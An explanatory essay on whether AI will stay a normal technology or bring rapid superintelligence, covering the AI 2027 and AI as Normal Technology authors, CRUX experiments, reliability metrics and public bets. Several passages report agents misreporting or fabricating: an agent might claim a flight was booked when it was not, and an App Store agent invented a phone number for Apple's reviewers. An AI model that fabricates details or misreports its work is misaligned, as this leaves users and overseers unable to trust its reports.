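Both groups published their best-known work in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which companies automate AI research and soon build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicted that AI would start improving itself in this way within 2 to 10 years. The group doesn't expect slow adoption to hold this back much, because they think the boldest users set the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve a diagnostic tool, but the group cites a study in which 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

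In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but gradual. In their newsletter of the same name, they explain that their prediction doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. Even if models keep improving quickly, companies still have to turn them into products, people have to learn to use them, and organizations and laws have to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis. This makes the thesis hard to test by measuring what models can do.

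The two groups also disagree about which question is central to their dispute. Scott Alexander, another *AI 2027* writer, sees whether AI will improve itself as a central question. Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discussed this in their essay, because they think the main obstacles are outside the AI and a better design can't remove them. When Kokotajlo's group asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would look much like 2025.

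### The search for a near-term disagreement

In July 2025 Larsen and Kapoor attended a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, along with Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. It was probably the workshop on automating AI research that Newman, Khan and colleagues describe in *When AI Builds AI*. For two days the three looked for questions about the next few years on which the two sides strongly disagreed, and they were surprised to find none.

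Carlini then drafted a statement based on his conversations with both sides, and the others revised it until they felt it represented their views. He, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor published it in *Asterisk* in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Carlini's role was a little like an arbiter's, although he also signed the essay and there was no experiment.

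Much of the agreement depends on whether strong AGI has arrived. The six define strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best humans, and do nearly everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI will be a fairly normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They also agree that if it arrives within a decade, the world will not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful.

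The period chosen also helps explain why the search failed. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033, all later than the dates they had given in April. So even they thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though only barely, in the group's own words. A list of predictions that stops in 2029 leaves out most of what the two sides disagree about.

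### A flight to Paris

On reliability, the six worried mainly about rare but serious errors. They expected AI to score well on benchmark versions of everyday tasks such as shopping online, filing taxes and scheduling meetings. But none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A human travel agent may choose an inconvenient departure time, but won't send a customer to London by mistake. An AI agent might get lost on the website, fail to book anything and then report that it had booked the flight.

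An assistant that gets 99 bookings in 100 right is useful to someone who checks the details before paying. But if a travel company let it handle 100,000 bookings unsupervised, about 1,000 customers would end up with the wrong ticket or no ticket. The six therefore expected AI to be useful where people can check its work, but thought that in 2029 it might still be unfit for high-assurance uses, where mistakes are too serious to tolerate. Showing that an agent is fit for such uses is also hard, because a failure that happens once in 1,000 bookings usually won't appear in 100 trials.

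"None of us would be that surprised" is a weak forecast, because it would not be wrong even if agents booked flights perfectly in 2029. Someone who puts the chance of unreliable booking at 20% and someone who puts it at 70% could both say it, even though they would gladly bet against each other at even odds. The six gave no probability and no rule for how many failed bookings would make an agent unreliable.

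The six still disagreed about how much to conclude from benchmark scores. All of them thought that by 2027 or 2028, AI might outscore the best humans on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Narayanan and Kapoor would not conclude much from this, because they think these benchmarks have poor construct validity. A model could be superhuman at SWE-Bench, a set of software bugs to fix, and still be unable to replace a software engineer. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accept that there is a gap between scores and useful work, but think it is smaller. They treat some benchmarks, such as RE-Bench (a set of research-engineering problems), as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

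The two sides also disagreed about how long the errors would last. Kokotajlo's side expected them to disappear plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected this to take much longer. This would make a good bet if they could agree on what counts as fixed.

### The shared forecasts after one year

The forecast about reliability looks reasonable so far, with three years to go. On 24 November 2026, the OpenClaw Foundation released ShellBench, a set of 100 everyday tasks in which an agent gets a short request and works with emails, receipts, spreadsheets and calendar exports. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that agents using the leading models failed to fully complete about four in ten tasks, a much higher failure rate than the occasional mistaken booking to London that the six had in mind. *Research finds AI agents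 haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* (Hale, 2026) reported that agents were still not very good at browsing the web on their own, which they would have to do to book a flight.

The forecast about benchmarks is also coming true so far. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reported that models had reached the top of many prominent benchmarks within two years, and were nearly at the top of several of the replacements too.

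The forecast about science has done worse. All six expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. But in 2026, AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics. The six could reply that mathematics is not a science, or that people still chose the problems and checked the proofs. They had not defined "independently" or "new science", so nobody can be certain that the forecast has failed, but it looks much too cautious.

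They had also expected partial automation to speed up AI research, "but not dramatically so". METR tentatively estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It is hard to judge the prediction by this estimate, because people will disagree about whether a doubling is dramatic.

Agreement between opponents is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than people might hope. As with the joint account of income and happiness, nobody had much reason to attack the forecast about science, because it suited Narayanan and Kapoor and was compatible with the other side's median dates. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters and experts disagreed with each other, but both underestimated near-term progress.

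### An app for the App Store

The six wrote that they were still working together on ways to tell early which future was coming. Kapoor and Narayanan also launched a project called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) with a different team. Its 17 initial members came from universities, government, nonprofits and industry, and their expectations about AI varied. None had written *AI 2027*, but Kokotajlo took part in conversations that informed the project, and Carlini commented on the first task.

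CRUX runs what its members call open-world evaluations. They give an agent one long task in the real world, step in when it gets stuck on something incidental, and then read the record of what it did. Kapoor and colleagues think benchmark scores can overstate or understate a model's abilities. If software can grade a task automatically, developers can also train a model to do it, so a high score may not carry over to other tasks. A model may also fail a task it could otherwise do because it ran into a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out.

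In the first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The team was more interested in the paperwork than the programming. The paperwork included security certificates, a published privacy policy and Apple's review forms. The team used Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, software that lets a model operate a computer and work for days. After two dry runs that didn't involve Apple, the agent took 45 minutes to write a breathing exercise app, fill out the forms and submit it. Apple approved the app ten days later.

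The team counted two errors by the agent. It could not find login details that the team had given it earlier, and a person had to help. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for a real one, which nobody noticed until the team reviewed the records. People stepped in four other times, which Kapoor and colleagues attribute to Apple's requirements or to their own setup. For example, Apple deliberately prevents software from approving certain logins. The finished app also has a sound switch that doesn't work.

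The run cost about $1,000, but writing and submitting the app cost about $25. Most of the rest went on checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. The team warned Apple four weeks before publishing, because spammers might soon be able to submit thousands of apps this way.

This is good evidence of the agent's capability but very little of its reliability. Kapoor and colleagues wanted to find the most an agent could do with help, so that companies like Apple would have time to prepare. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the team never saw how the agent would have handled a rejection. Another team would struggle to repeat the experiment exactly, because it depended on outside websites, Apple's staff and the researchers' decisions about when to help the agent.

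### Two research papers

The next experiment was much closer to the dispute with Kokotajlo's side. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about controlling the personality traits of language models by changing their weights, and the other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write a paper on each question. People who had worked on the original papers then graded the agent's papers.

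They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without human help, and their first ideas resembled the researchers' own. But the agents abandoned those ideas after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial data, and wrote up negative results. In the second paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

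A better setup might have helped, so the team repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. Most of the problems recurred, although this agent used its whole budget in just over two days. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's ability to do AI research.

Twelve collaborators predicted the results before seeing any. Their median estimates were a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance and a 60% chance that it would contain something of interest to the original researchers, which both papers did. They were too pessimistic about the agent's engineering. Nine of the eleven who answered an open question about failures expected the agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve.

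In July 2026, shortly before these results came out, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter that described the companies as close to fully automating AI research, according to IFP, a think tank. A signer could accept both rejections without changing their mind. Kirgis and colleagues grant that faster AI progress may not require the open-ended skills they tested. It may come mostly from well-defined engineering, which the agents did well. A reader of the joint essay had already asked Kokotajlo's side whether their timelines would hold if AI did most of the engineering while people still supplied the creative ideas. An answer written down before the experiment would have made its result much more useful.

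### How adversarial CRUX is

CRUX has adopted several practices from adversarial collaboration. In the second experiment, the team collected predictions beforehand, released reviews and records, and reported that members disagreed about why the agents failed. Some blamed a lack of creativity, while others thought the agents had become locked into their early conclusions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon lead to runaway superintelligence.

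A core team of five people, all at Princeton, ran the second experiment and drafted the paper, while people who expected different results mostly gave advice. There was no neutral arbiter, and nobody from the *AI 2027* side helped choose the questions or agreed in advance what a rejection would mean. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions. One member of the core team was also an author of one of the original papers. The graders may have been too harsh, though the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft either.

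CRUX is therefore one side's project, though that side takes its critics seriously. Kirgis and colleagues invite adversarial collaborations for their follow-up studies, so they don't regard their existing work as one.

### Measuring how agents fail

To find out whether an agent would book the right flight every time, researchers have to run the same task repeatedly. Rabanser and colleagues, who include Kapoor and Narayanan, did this with 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made the agents' tools fail at random.

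They calculated twelve measures, grouped under the four components of reliability: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. For consistency of outcomes, let p be the share of attempts at a task that succeed. The score for that task is

(2p − 1)².

Five successes in five attempts score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the agent at least behaves the same way each time. Robustness is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. For predictability, the agent states how confident it is that it has succeeded. If c is its confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the score is

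1 − average of (c − y)².

An agent that is 90% confident on a task and gets it wrong scores only 0.19 on it. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability rose much less than accuracy. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had just solved, and smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the request. Newer models broke rules less often and stated more realistic levels of confidence, but on GAIA they were no better at telling their successes from their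 failures. The most common violation on the airline tasks was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The choice of formula may account for some of the gap. If an agent's success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, although most customers would prefer the improved agent. Models that are beginning to solve hard tasks can therefore look less consistent than models that always fail at them. This objection doesn't apply to agents' trouble with reworded requests, which Rabanser and colleagues measured relative to each agent's normal accuracy.

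Some of the apparent unreliability came from the test itself. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only 26. With the faulty tasks included, agents looked less accurate and more overconfident because the answer key marked some of their correct work as wrong. Readers also found a mistake in how an earlier version of the paper calculated outcome consistency, and the team thanks them in the final version.

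*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also asks whether agents that act on the outside world or keep memories can recover from a failure, and whether people can govern them. It warns that rankings of agents can change with the choice of tasks and judge. This matters for a study that uses one set of agent software per benchmark and another language model to judge safety. Narayanan and Kapoor's own complaint about benchmarks also applies to the study, since it relies on GAIA and τ-bench, and neither requires an agent to buy a real ticket.

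Both sides of the joint essay can accept the main finding because they had already agreed that agents could do well on average and still fail badly. The finding is more relevant to the question of how soon the failures will end. Confidence and rule-following improved noticeably, which Rabanser and colleagues take as a sign that developers had worked on them. If so, consistency might also improve once developers make it a priority, as Kokotajlo's side would expect. But consistency has improved little so far, which for now fits Narayanan and Kapoor's slower timetable better.

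## The bet on whether image generators could follow a complex description

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*, made a bet about whether image generators could follow a complex description. The software would get ten attempts at each picture and had to get only one right. Rabanser and colleagues used a much stricter rule when they measured how consistent AI agents were. They had each agent attempt every task five times and counted the failures as well as the successes.

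### The claim and the terms

The dispute was about compositionality, which here means combining objects, properties and relations as a description specifies. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 was bad at this. Asked for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right, it drew most of the shapes and colours but often combined them wrongly. Alexander ran into the problem while designing stained-glass windows. He wrote on his blog that a slightly better language model would probably solve most of it, perhaps within a few months.

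A commenter called Vitor thought this was naive. He thought DALL-E 2 failed because it had no internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem "seems AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI. He offered Alexander a bet "in the spirit of adversarial collaboration".

Alexander explained in *My Bet* why he accepted the bet. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had published simple prompts that the language model GPT-2 got wrong, and Alexander found that a version of GPT-3 got five to seven of nine right. He expected the next DALL-E to be "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different", and to fix DALL-E 2's mistakes as GPT-3 had fixed many of GPT-2's.

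Alexander first proposed betting on a single stained-glass picture. Vitor asked for three out of five prompts of similar difficulty, and Alexander wrote them:

- stained glass: a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- oil painting: a man in a factory, looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art: a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
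- 3D render: an astronaut in space, holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- pixel art: a farmer inside a cathedral, holding a red basketball

On 1 June 2025 they would give these prompts to the best image generator available, which Alexander would choose, and make ten images for each. He would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images was "correct in every particular". The loser would pay $100. If they disagreed about the pictures, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would judge.

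### A victory declared too early

In September 2022 Alexander announced his victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. A Google employee had run the prompts through the company's Imagen model, and Alexander thought it had got the cat, the llama and the farmer right. Imagen would not draw people, so the prompts used robots instead, and Alexander accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer.

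Many readers disputed Alexander's claim. Edwin Chen, who ran Surge AI, a company that pays people to evaluate AI output, showed the pictures to ten of its raters. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. The ten split evenly on the best llama, because some doubted that the globe near its rear was a bell or was attached to the animal. None thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim, wrote "Sorry to Vitor and others", and added the episode to his public list of mistakes, according to the archived blog page *Edwin Chen*.

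Even under the standard "correct in every particular," raters had to decide how closely a globe must resemble a bell to count as one. The prompts could also be ambiguous. In "A man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat," either the man or the cat could be wearing the hat, although most raters read it as the cat.

Forecasters had trouble predicting how strict the judging would be. The community forecast on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) was 90% that some model would satisfy Chen during 2023, but none did. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Chen (2024) had five raters judge ten images per prompt from each generator. Midjourney failed on all 50 of its images, and DALL-E 3 passed the cat and farmer prompts.

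DALL-E 3 came close with the fox. Chen asked people who had not seen the prompt to describe two borderline pictures. They described the fox in one as floating beside the astronaut rather than being held. In the other, one person took the supposed lipstick for a cherry and another took it for a tongue. This is a good way to judge such pictures, because someone who expects lipstick is more likely to see it.

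### How the bet ended

By late 2024, some judges thought Google's Imagen 3 was good enough to win. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* passed it on four of the five prompts, all but the raven. Alexander gave a set of Imagen 3 pictures from that December three out of five, but Chen did not answer his messages, so Alexander waited for the deadline.

On 1 June 2025 GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, produced an acceptable picture for each of the five prompts on the first attempt. Alexander published the pictures in July in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, along with Gwern's verdict that Alexander had clearly won. Gwern was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Some readers still thought the ball was orange, that the factory looked more like a boiler room, or that the stained glass was unconvincing. If all three objections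 were right, only two of the pictures would have passed. But Alexander had used only one of his ten permitted attempts at each prompt.

These are the scores from each round:

| Prompt | Imagen, 2022 (Alexander) | Same pictures (Surge AI) | DALL-E 3, January 2024 (Chen) | Imagen 3, December 2024 (Alexander) | GPT-4o, June 2025 (Gwern) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | fail | fail | fail (0 of 10 images) | fail | pass |
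| Cat | pass | pass | pass (9 of 10) | pass | pass |
| Llama | pass | tied | fail (0 of 10) | pass | pass |
| Fox | fail | fail | fail (0 of 10) | fail | pass |
| Farmer | pass | fail | pass (2 of 10) | pass | pass |

### One success in ten, and ten in ten

Suppose a generator draws a particular prompt correctly with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

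pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

and the chance of success in all k is

pass^k = pᵏ.

Researchers use these two measures for AI agents. More attempts raise pass@k and lower pass^k, so the same system can look better or worse depending on which one its tester reports:

| Chance that one image is right | At least one of 3 right | All 3 right | At least one of 10 right | All 10 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 0.8% | 89% | about 1 in 10 million |
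| 90% | 99.9% | 73% | almost 100% | 35% |

Alexander and Vitor's bet required a generator to produce at least one correct image in ten tries (pass@10) on at least three of five prompts, so Alexander could have won with only three correct images out of 50. A generator that got each image right 20% of the time would have an 89% chance of passing any one prompt (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and Alexander would win about 99% of the time. Even with a generator that got about one image in fifteen right, he would have had an even chance of winning.

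In 2022, Alexander also tried Parti, another Google model. It passed two prompts within the ten images allowed for each and drew a third correctly in the eleventh. By his scoring, Parti would have won him the bet if the terms had allowed one more image per prompt.

DALL-E 3 was much more reliable on some of the prompts it passed than on others. Chen counted nine correct images out of ten for the cat and only two out of ten for the farmer, yet both count as passes. A magazine could have used DALL-E 3 for pictures like the cat with an occasional second try, but for pictures like the farmer it would have had to look through about five images to find a usable one. If the terms had required all ten images to be right, DALL-E 3 would have failed every prompt.

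DALL-E 3 also got 11 of its 50 images right, or 22%. It would almost certainly have won with that success rate on every prompt, but all its successes came from two prompts, so it lost. The bet therefore tested capability, meaning how many of the five scenes a generator could draw at all, and did not measure how often it could draw them.

For the same reason, an average success rate isn't enough to calculate pass^k. In the test by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 completed almost half of the business tasks in all twenty attempts. If the tasks had all been equally hard for it, its average success rate would imply that it did so for only about 0.03% of them.

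GPT-4o did better than the bet required, because it needed only one attempt per prompt. Alexander wrote that earlier models got some pictures right "by coincidence", while "4o just works". He may well be right, but five pictures are too few to show it. GPT-4o's success rate on these prompts was probably above 55%, since a generator with that rate would get all five right only about once in twenty tries. Ten correct images in a row would have been stronger evidence, because the same generator would manage that only about once in 400 tries.

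### What Vitor conceded

Vitor accepted that he lost. He thought the terms were broadly right but the prompts a little too easy, and that he had been slightly too pessimistic. He said he would have won a two-year bet. That is probably true, since DALL-E 3 had passed only two prompts in January 2024, but nobody seems to have run the test that June, when a two-year bet would have ended. Alexander's first guess of a few months was also wrong, even by his own scoring of Imagen 3.

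Vitor still considered compositionality a main weakness of these systems. He had recently asked Claude to add a small feature to a program. Claude described the changes well but returned about half of the program, which no longer ran.

Vitor was more upset about how Alexander had treated him. In 2022 he had woken up to hundreds of comments about a bet that was supposedly over, and nobody had asked whether he agreed. He also said he had never accepted robots in place of people. In *Open Thread 390*, Alexander apologized and admitted that he had shifted the terms slightly and had claimed, retracted and reclaimed victory without consulting Vitor. Vitor said he had not received an apology in 2022. Alexander had in fact apologized briefly that year, but in a blog announcement rather than a message to Vitor. In Kahneman's kind of joint study, an arbiter would have had to hear both sides before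 anyone announced a result.

### Marcus's objection

Marcus, who has made his own bets about AI, agreed that Alexander had won this bet. But in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* he objected to Alexander describing it as a bet that AI would "master image compositionality". Success on five prompts doesn't show mastery. The prompts had also been public for three years, so a company could have trained its model on them or on similar pictures.

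Marcus then wrote a harder prompt describing five figures on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. GPT-4o failed all four attempts. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had one wheel.

Alexander replied that he had already dealt with everything except the point about training data. His victory post included a prompt that GPT-4o got wrong, for a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth. He compared this failure to that of a person who hears a long instruction once and can't keep all of it in mind, though he admitted he couldn't prove it. On training data, he said GPT-4o did just as well on new prompts of similar difficulty.

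Marcus's own tests support Alexander on that last point. GPT-4o correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist balances a red basketball on a blue frisbee, from a prompt about as complicated as those in the bet. Memorized pictures are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

Marcus is right about mastery, and Alexander had been more careful in 2022. In *Open Thread 242* he stood by his view that Imagen's pictures were only "some evidence" about what larger models could do. Marcus had also offered to bet that he and a colleague would find many reasoning failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected them to succeed. He claimed that particular small flaws would disappear. The two men predicted fairly similar behavior from the software, and disagreed mainly about what a success or a failure would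 mean.

### What happened to the original claims

The result is strong evidence against Vitor's suggestion that prompts like these need something close to human-level AI, since GPT-4o was far from that. It is much weaker evidence about his idea of an internal world model. Nobody examined GPT-4o's internals, so it may have succeeded without such a model or may have acquired one.

The result also does not confirm that making models larger was enough. DALL-E 3, the model Alexander had imagined in 2022, did not meet the bet's terms. Outsiders believe that GPT-4o builds a picture piece by piece, much as it writes text, whereas DALL-E 2 starts from random noise and gradually cleans it up. If so, the change of method may have mattered as much as the larger model. The terms covered only the pictures, so a model built in any way could have won the bet for Alexander.

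Newer generators can handle at least some harder scenes. In 2022 Marcus had used the phrase "horse rides astronaut" to argue that unusual descriptions require more than statistical matching, and in June 2025 he maintained in *Image generation* that the models still lacked deep understanding of language. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. The riders are in the right order, though the astronaut's toes bend unnaturally. Again, a single picture shows only that the model can draw such a scene, not how reliably it does so. Marcus has predicted that failures of compositionality will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Both he and Alexander could be right if generators keep learning to draw prompts that were once too hard for them but still fail on longer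 ones.

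## Bets on lists of tasks

Alexander and Vitor's bet covered only five pictures, so it could show very little about AI progress in general. People with broader disagreements have listed a variety of tasks and bet on how many AI would be able to do by a certain date.

### Seven milestones

In April 2022 a writer on the forum LessWrong estimated a more than 30% chance that AI was three to seven years from being extremely dangerous. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who expected slower progress, thought this was strongly overstated. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can do), they offered to bet up to $1,000 that developers would reach no more than one of seven milestones. Takers could bet at even odds with a deadline of 1 January 2026, or stake $3 against every $1 from Barnett and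 Besiroglu with a deadline of 1 January 2030.

Barnett later went through the list again and was shocked by how poorly he had chosen:

| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | The trend pointed to more than 90% within a few years |
| One training run with over 10³⁰ calculations, or $1 billion of computing | Likely if the growth in computing power continued |
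| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
| Over 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test | Incorrect programs could pass the test |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Probably easier than he had been led to believe |
| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away at near-human speed, with errors in under 1% of tests | Still a sound prediction |
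| A self-driving Tesla that makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Not a long distance, since most people drive further in a lifetime |

Barnett and Besiroglu set a maximum error rate for the robot and the car, so these tasks test reliability. A video of a robot stacking plates would not count without a figure for how often the robot malfunctioned. Tesla's statistics would have to include mistakes that a human driver stepped in to prevent.

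Only two people took the bet. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on 2030. Helm-Burger therefore needed a 75% chance of two or more milestones to break even, and Barnett and Besiroglu needed a 25% chance of at most one. Barnett expected to lose the 2030 bet when he made it, but he took it because he thought his chance of winning was good enough for the odds.

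One reader pointed out that these odds hardly contradicted the LessWrong post, because someone can give dangerous AI a 30% chance and still not be 75% sure of two milestones by 2030. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who took AGI that seriously should think them much more likely. That reply is reasonable, but the reader was right about the odds. Barnett and Besiroglu could have offered the 2030 bet while believing they had a 70% chance of losing it, so the offer didn't show much confidence in slow progress.

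Other readers complained that money is useless to someone who wins a bet on catastrophe. One mentioned how the economist Bryan Caplan and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had solved this in their bet on the end of the world. Caplan paid Yudkowsky in advance, and Yudkowsky has to pay him if the world still exists in 2030. Barnett and Besiroglu also offered to split a long bet into a series of two-year contracts.

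### Conceding before the deadline

In June 2022 Google's Minerva model scored over 50% on MATH, up from a previous record of 6.9%. Barnett had relied on other people's descriptions of the test when he made the bet. After Minerva's result, he downloaded the problems and looked through them. Many were routine, and some were simple enough for ordinary calculation software to solve. He concluded that the test was surprisingly easy, not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics.

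Mostly for that reason, Barnett lowered his chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. These were the break-even probabilities, so he no longer expected to profit from either bet. One reader offered to replace MATH with something harder and bet again, but Barnett declined because he did not want to choose carelessly a second time.

By the end of the year, Barnett had changed his mind about AI timelines as well as the test. In *Updating my AI timelines*, Barnett (2022) wrote that ChatGPT had persuaded him that language models could keep up a long chain of reasoning more easily than he had thought. He also now expected companies to spend more on training and governments to cause shorter delays. His median date for AI to push world economic growth above 30% a year moved from about 2070 to 2047.

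Barnett conceded in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, although he did not think he had lost yet. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the terms required more than 80% in each of its 57 subjects, and OpenAI had not published those scores. He wrote that he expected any win to be on a technicality and did not look forward to "years of people declaring victory early". Besiroglu conceded that December. Both paid, although one of the winners reserved the right to return the money if events unexpectedly went the other way.

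They would have lost anyway, because AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in 2025. More than three years after the offer, one reader concluded that the other mathematics and benchmark milestones had also been met, but that the two "real world" milestones, presumably the dishwashing robot and the Tesla, had not. Nobody formally judged the list, because both men had already conceded.

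The two milestones with a maximum error rate therefore seem to have stayed unmet longer than the test-score milestones. This is only weak evidence that reliability comes later than capability, because both also involve machines moving in the physical world and depend on someone publishing the right statistics. In February 2025, traders on Manifold's prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* still gave the pair an 8% chance of winning on the 2026 terms. Barnett had said the pair could win if developers stopped publishing results on the chosen benchmarks.

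Besiroglu has since taken the optimistic side in a bet with the mathematician Daniel Litt about AI-written research papers. Litt described the bet in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). Barnett still separates what AI can do from what it does to the economy. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast in which Barnett expected *AI 2027* to look roughly correct until about 2029, but did not expect American economic growth above 15% in any year up to then. He had made the same distinction in 2022, when he said there was a huge gap between good benchmark scores and a reshaped economy. Losing a bet on benchmarks gave him no strong reason to abandon that view.

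### Offers that Elon Musk did not accept

Marcus began proposing bets on lists of tasks a few weeks after Barnett and Besiroglu did. Elon Musk had tweeted that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029, and Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet. Marcus had compiled five tasks with the computer scientist Ernest Davis: following a film, answering questions about a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of code without a bug, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. Musk would win if AI could do at least three. The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and others soon brought the pool to $500,000. Musk did not reply. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, argued that Musk should either accept the bet or admit that his predictions were off-the-cuff hunches.

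In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus challenged him again, and the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Marcus put the offer to Musk in an open letter, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, but Musk did not accept.

These refusals are weak evidence of what Musk believed. Wadhwa and Marcus themselves wrote that half a million dollars is "chump change" to him, so he had almost nothing to gain even from a bet he was sure to win, and a public loss could have embarrassed him. The second bet would also have needed a definition of "smarter". Taylor judged Musk's forecast mostly false at the end of 2025, but added that it was hard to evaluate because AI is so much better at some things than others.

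### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed to bet against Marcus. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (30 December 2024), they agreed on ten tasks, including four of the five that Marcus had offered Musk. They left out cooking and other physical work because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics and they did not want the result to depend on hardware advances.

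If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. They also agreed in advance that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

Most of the tasks include some condition about reliability:

| Task | Reliability condition |
|---|---|
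| Follow a new film, summarize it and explain the characters | Invents nothing that did not happen |
| Answer questions about new novels | Does so "reliably" |
| Write biographies and obituaries | No obvious hallucinations (made-up statements) |
| Learn new video games within minutes or hours | Can do this with almost any game |
| Write persuasive legal briefs | No invented cases |
| Write over 10,000 lines of code from a plain description | Does so "reliably", without bugs |
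| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction | None |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | None |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | None |
| Translate mathematical proofs into a form that software can check | 20 successes out of 20 |

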